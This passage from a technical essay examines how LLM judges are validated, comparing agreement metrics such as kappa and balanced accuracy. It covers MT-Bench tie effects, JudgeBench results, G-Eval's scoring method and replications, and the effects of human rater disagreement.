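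Collot and colleagues acknowledge that the argument assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, but Llama-3 8B doesn't. Humans scored the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama-2 almost equally, at 56 and 56.5, while Llama-3 8B gave them 73.25 and 82.75. As a result, it ranked the 13B model fifth, while humans ranked it eighth. A judge can make errors like this and still have a high J on a pooled sample.

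In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that under mild assumptions even weak judges can reveal the true ranking if they give one of two verdicts, but that this no longer holds with three or more levels. The good rankings in the trivia experiment are therefore weak evidence that judges scoring from 1 to 5 would also rank well.

Collot and colleagues repeat the objection that kappa can drop sharply when one label dominates. But switching to J wouldn't always help a judge with a negative kappa, because with two labels J is negative too.

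J and kappa can rank the same judges differently. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), and the paper calls it the better judge. But kappa, computed from the same counts, is higher for B (0.42 against 0.38).

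A and B are almost equally good for comparing models with violation rates near 8%. A preserves more of any real difference between the models, but it flags more responses (20% against 12%), which makes its measured rates noisier. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B. At a fixed violation rate, this ratio is proportional to the Matthews correlation coefficient, the alternative to kappa mentioned earlier.

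Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. They didn't include kappa, pi or the Matthews coefficient, so the simulation doesn't show how those measures compare with balanced accuracy. They drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than chance. Balanced accuracy seems a good choice when the labels are reliable and the aim is to compare rates, but the case against chance-corrected measures is mostly theoretical.

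### A 34-point gap that is mostly about ties

*Reliability without Validity* reports that agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench for all 21 of its judges, including much newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that agreement figures greatly overstate how well judges discriminate.

Most of that gap seems to come from ties rather than chance correction. The paper's agreement figure leaves out pairs of answers that humans called a tie, while its kappa appears to include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51, a gap of about 34 points. If humans and the judge each choose the first answer half the time, 84.9% agreement without ties gives a kappa of 0.70, so chance correction explains only about 15 of those points. The paper's own explanation doesn't account for the gap either, because it puts chance agreement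 at one third, which would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of about 0.77.

Ties can easily account for the rest. If a judge never declares a tie, agrees with people on a share $a$ of the other pairs, and people call a share $t$ of all pairs ties, then with balanced labels

$$\kappa = (2a - 1)\,\frac{1 - t}{1 + t}$$

With $a = 0.849$, kappa falls to 0.51 once people call 15% of the pairs ties. LLM judges do seem reluctant to call ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions and struggled to recognise the ties that people saw. *Reliability without Validity* may also have added ties when it prepared the human labels. LMSYS (2023) describes 3,300 human votes in the MT-Bench data it published, but the later paper uses 2,391 comparisons without explaining the difference. Six models make 15 pairs, which over 80 two-turn questions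 gives 2,400 comparisons. That is close to 2,391, so the paper probably merged several votes on the same comparison. If it counted split votes as ties, this would have increased the number of ties.

The original MT-Bench study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), shows the same effect. It reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Wizwand's *LLM Evaluation Agreement on MT-bench First Turn*, a page that collects the study's figures, lists 85% agreement for GPT-4 without ties and 66% with them, compared with 81% and 63% for pairs of humans. With three equally common labels, 66% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.49, and 63% gives 0.45. The kappas of the 21 newer judges, from 0.38 to 0.51, are therefore close to what two people would achieve. They are low because people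 often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so they don't show that the judges are poor.

### When there is a right answer

On *JudgeBench*, a different work from JUDGE-BENCH, the same 21 judges are much further apart. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one correct answer and one containing an error in each pair. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The labels come from the known solutions instead of human preferences, because people also find such errors hard to spot.

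In a 2024 test by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the right answer in 57% of pairs with the better of two prompts and 51% with the simpler one. They showed it each pair twice, once in each order, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o beat chance by more than Tan and colleagues suggest when they call its results barely better than guessing.

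The kappas in *Reliability without Validity* range from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), where judges have to match human preferences. But on JudgeBench, where they have to find mistakes, the kappas rise with each newer model, from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61.

Rankings also change a lot between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th to 20th, and MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. The MT-Bench ranks mean little, though, because the kappas of neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, which is probably less than the sampling error of each kappa. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stays in the top three on all three of the paper's benchmarks. The paper claims the same for Claude Opus 4.6, but its own table puts that judge fourth on RewardBench.

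Repeating a test doesn't reveal a poor judge either. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same MT-Bench pairs (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99). But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of this bias. The paper sensibly recommends swapping the order of the answers as well as repeating the test.

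These results probably understate what the newer judges can do, because the researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. They did this to keep the comparison even and to stop long reasoning from cutting off verdicts. Reasoning makes a large difference on this kind of task. In Tan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% on JudgeBench with low reasoning and 81% with high.

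## What the G-Eval correlations do and do not show

Bavaresco and colleagues list G-Eval among the earlier studies that found LLM judges effective. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score news summaries and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human scores, higher than any earlier automatic method had achieved. People conclude from figures like this that the judge orders those summaries much as people do, that its scores are at the right level, that it will do as well on other tasks, and that it can replace human raters. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

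### How G-Eval scores a text

G-Eval scores one quality at a time. To score the coherence of a summary, it works as follows:

1. The user writes a short description of the task and a definition of coherence, with a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The model reads this text, followed by the words "Evaluation Steps:", and writes its own instructions. For coherence, GPT-4 wrote three steps: find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. Liu and colleagues call this automatic chain-of-thought, but the steps are the same for every summary.
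3. The model then receives all of this text with an article, a summary and a form to fill in, which allows only a score.
4. The final score is the average of the possible scores $s_i$, weighted by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives to each:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i$$

G-Eval weights each possible score by its probability because models usually answer in whole numbers and often favour one, such as 3, which leaves many summaries tied. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 replies for each text and used the frequency of each score instead. If a summary gets eleven 3s, seven 2s and two 4s, its score is 2.75.

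### What Liu and colleagues found

The G-Eval paper tests its method on three sets of human ratings. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, Topical-Chat has replies in conversations, and QAGS has summaries that people checked for factual consistency. The table gives average Spearman correlations for G-Eval and two older metrics. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference text, and UniEval is a smaller language model that evaluates texts by answering questions about them.

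| | ROUGE-L | UniEval | G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | G-Eval, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.165 | 0.474 | 0.401 | 0.514 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.244 | 0.417 | 0.585 | 0.588 |
| QAGS | 0.156 | 0.575 | 0.461 | 0.611 |

The headline figure of 0.514 doesn't match the other figures in the paper's table. GPT-4's correlations for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance are 0.582, 0.507, 0.506 and 0.547, which average 0.536. The error makes G-Eval look slightly worse than it was.

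When GPT-4 was asked only for a score from 1 to 5, its average correlation across the same four qualities was 0.47, level with UniEval. Adding the task description and criterion raised it to 0.52, and adding the model-written steps raised it to 0.54. So most of the gain came from the task description and criterion. The printed prompt for QAGS has no evaluation steps, only a one-line definition and a question.

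Liu and colleagues also warn that G-Eval may favour text written by LLMs. On average, it scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human-written ones. However, those judges hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07).

### The same three sources in JUDGE-BENCH

JUDGE-BENCH includes data from all three sources, and its results for GPT-4o look much worse than G-Eval's on two of them. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation was 0.35 on SummEval and 0.26 on Topical Chat's graded labels, and its kappa on Topical Chat's categorical labels was 0.05. On QAGS, its kappa was 0.72. With two labels, the ordinary linear (Pearson) correlation is never lower than a positive kappa, so this result compares well with G-Eval's average Pearson correlation of 0.60.

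Neither of the 2024 studies ran G-Eval's full procedure, so this is not a failed replication. "Judging the Judges" doesn't discuss or cite G-Eval, and its judges gave verdicts instead of graded scores. JUDGE-BENCH used a later model and based its SummEval prompt on the human raters' instructions. It also took one reply per item, with randomness turned off, instead of averaging 20 replies as G-Eval did.

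Invalid replies explain part of the gap on SummEval. JUDGE-BENCH limited GPT-4o to five tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply and replaced the 13% of replies that were invalid with random scores. If the random scores had the same spread as the real ones, they would have lowered the correlation by about 13%, from roughly 0.40. They would have lowered it more if the real scores were bunched near one end of the scale and the random ones were not. With chain-of-thought prompts and up to 1,000 tokens, GPT-4o reached 0.45. Mixtral-8x22B, whose replies were all valid, reached 0.54 with the standard prompt and none of G-Eval's techniques.

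On Topical Chat, the two papers almost certainly used different sets of replies. The full set has 360 replies, six for each of 60 conversations, but JUDGE-BENCH lists only 60 items. Its significance tests support the smaller number. GPT-4o's correlations on the four graded properties averaged 0.26 and varied little, yet only two were significant at the 5% level. A correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant with 60 items but only about 0.10 with 360, so all four should have been significant if JUDGE-BENCH had used the full set.

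The human labels also seem to be noisier in JUDGE-BENCH's version. Its three raters had an alpha of 0.08, so by the formula given earlier, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.45, whereas G-Eval scored 0.59 on its own version. The kappa of 0.05 is even less informative. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o reached 0.57, but this is an average over two properties, and the standard deviation of 0.61 implies that one kappa was close to 1 and the other about 0.14. Such a large jump from 0.05 suggests that the result depends on a few rare labels.

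### Averaging within articles or across the dataset

Liu and colleagues calculated what they call summary-level correlations on SummEval. For each of the 100 articles, they correlated G-Eval's scores for the 16 summaries with the human scores, then averaged the correlations. Bavaresco and colleagues don't specify their method, but they report one significance test per property, which suggests a single correlation over all 1,600 summaries.

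The two methods can give very different results. Suppose people score three summaries of one article 1, 2 and 3, and three summaries of another article 3, 4 and 5. A judge scores the first three 3, 4 and 5, and the other three 1, 2 and 3. Within each article, the judge ranks the summaries in the same order as people do, so the average correlation is 1. Over all six summaries, the Spearman correlation is −0.26, because the judge scores the first article's summaries higher on average, while people score the second's higher.

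In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) calculated Pearson correlations both across the whole dataset and within conversations, using the same ChatGPT ratings of Topical-Chat replies. With G-Eval's procedure, the average correlation over four qualities was 0.43 across the dataset and 0.55 within conversations. For groundedness, which is whether a reply uses the fact supplied with the conversation, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.69. Some of the gap between G-Eval and JUDGE-BENCH on SummEval could therefore come from the averaging method alone.

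### Re-testing G-Eval

Chiang and Lee mainly wanted to re-test G-Eval's design. They used ChatGPT because they had little access to GPT-4. The table shows the average of their four Pearson correlations on SummEval, calculated across the whole dataset.

| Prompt | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| G-Eval's (model-written steps, score only) | 0.39 |
| Score only, without the steps | 0.35 |
| Score first, then explain it | 0.50 |
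| Analyse the summary, then score it | 0.52 |

The model-written steps raised the correlation with human ratings for three of the four qualities but lowered it for fluency, and they brought no significant gain on Topical-Chat. Asking for an explanation helped much more. This is surprising when the explanation comes after the score, because a language model can't base the score on text it hasn't written yet. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its score gives scores that are easier to justify.

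The results from G-Eval's prompt also depended on the sampling settings and the prompt's wording. Making the replies less random lowered the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.29, and adding an instruction to act as a human annotator also reduced it to 0.29. The prompts that asked for explanations were much less sensitive to these changes. A published correlation therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and sampling settings, and a user who changes any of them needs to check it again.

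Chiang and Lee couldn't reproduce G-Eval's published numbers, even with its released code and GPT-4 replies. They call their results "quite different", but the differences look minor for Kendall's tau, the only statistic both papers report for SummEval. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The two papers' figures differ by at most 0.024, and the recalculated average of 0.44 is still above UniEval's 0.38.

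Later studies have used the same data without repeating the whole procedure. Calderon et al. and Omar et al. tested newer judges on SummEval with their own prompts, and a 2024 study re-analysed G-Eval's original scores to see how human disagreement affects them.

### When human raters disagree

That study is *Beyond Correlation*, by Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024). They argue that disagreement among people can make a judge look better than it is, and they test this by sorting items by how much the human raters agreed. The clearest example is MNLI, where five people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each item 20 times. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for one part of MNLI.

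| Items | Share of items | Among the human raters | Judge's majority label and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the judge seems to do as well as a person, but only because it scores higher than a person on items people disagree about, which makes up for its lower score on the clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern on SNLI (a similar dataset), on MT-Bench and, using G-Eval's scores, on SummEval.

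The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because the value of 1.00 is a result of the sorting, and a sixth person would not always agree with the other five either. The table gives an upper bound on how often that person would disagree. If all raters are interchangeable, the sixth is the lone dissenter at most a fifth as often as one of the first five is. That is at most 5% of all items, or about 9% of the items on which the first five agreed. Claude 3 Sonnet disagreed with the unanimous label on 11% of them, so it may be only slightly worse than another person. On SNLI, the same calculation gives a limit of about 10%, but the judge disagreed on 20%, so it is worse than another person would be on that dataset.

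Noisy labels probably explain only part of why G-Eval's correlation on SummEval is 0.51 rather than 1. If agreement between two raters is about 0.60, as estimated earlier, a perfect judge would still reach a correlation of about 0.90 with three raters per summary. The limit is probably lower within a single article, because 16 summaries of the same text differ less from each other.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, raise a different problem: some items have more than one reasonable label. A rater who thinks a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic must still pick one. For item $i$, they model the labels that people give as

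$$O_i = F_i\,E_i\,\theta_i^{*}$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the share of raters who consider each set of answers reasonable, $E_i$ describes their slips, and $F_i$ describes how they choose when forced to give one answer. Researchers normally see only $O_i$. An even split between "toxic" and "not toxic" may mean that people hold opposite views, or that everyone finds both answers acceptable.

This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 70 of 100 comments have a clear answer and 30 could go either way, and people forced to choose always call those 30 "not toxic". Judge A gets the 70 clear comments right and, like people, treats the other 30 as ambiguous, but it calls them "toxic" when forced to choose, so it agrees with people on 70 comments. Judge B calls the 30 "not toxic" but gets 10 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees on 90. B scores higher on the usual check, although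 only B made real mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial LLMs as judges of toxicity on the Civil Comments dataset. The judge chosen by standard methods performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. This is the largest gap they found, and it comes from a single dataset with a highly subjective label, so it doesn't show the typical loss. They propose asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. The same problem could affect SummEval, where a rater may think a summary deserves either a 3 or a 4.

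### Which conclusions the correlation supports

The correlations support the claim that G-Eval orders SummEval's summaries somewhat as people do. Its Kendall's tau of 0.418 means that, ignoring ties, it puts about 71% of pairs of summaries of the same article in the human order, compared with about 69% for UniEval and 56% for ROUGE-L. That level of agreement is useful, but G-Eval still makes many errors on single summaries. Averaging scores over many texts may rank whole systems more accurately, as it did in the trivia experiment.

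The correlation is no evidence that the scores are at the right level, since a judge can correlate perfectly with human raters without ever giving the same score as them. For example, Chiang and Lee found that G-Eval's released fluency prompt uses a scale from 1 to 3, while SummEval's human raters used 1 to 5. A judge using the 1-to-3 scale can't give a 4 or a 5, yet the reported correlation for fluency is 0.506, almost the same as for consistency.

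A good result on one task is also weak evidence about others. JUDGE-BENCH found enormous variation across tasks for a single model, and Liu and colleagues' own results show signs of it. G-Eval with GPT-3.5 matches the GPT-4 version on Topical-Chat, but on the harder half of QAGS its Pearson correlation is 0.21, against 0.56 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and that evaluating replies to open-ended instructions needs more research.

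Deciding whether an LLM judge can replace human raters requires comparing it with another human rater. Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues made this comparison, but Liu and colleagues didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro's good result on SummEval is much stronger evidence for replacing raters on that dataset than G-Eval's 2023 correlation, but it applies to a different model and prompt from the ones G-Eval used.

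A moderate correlation can be enough to beat earlier automatic metrics, which defenders of G-Eval can fairly say was its only aim. ROUGE-L's correlation on SummEval is only 0.165, and JUDGE-BENCH's results don't contradict G-Eval's claim to beat earlier metrics, because it included neither ROUGE nor UniEval. But the G-Eval abstract's claim to have beaten all previous methods on summarization "by a large margin" fits ROUGE better than UniEval, which G-Eval led by 0.04 on both SummEval and QAGS. On Topical-Chat, its lead over UniEval is 0.17 by Spearman correlation but only 0.02 by Pearson. The paper reports no significance tests for any of these differences.

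Someone who would otherwise use ROUGE to score summaries therefore has good reason to prefer G-Eval, but that doesn't justify replacing human raters. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues examined how stable and reliable ChatGPT and GPT-4 are at scoring summaries, and concluded that they do not yet match human evaluators.
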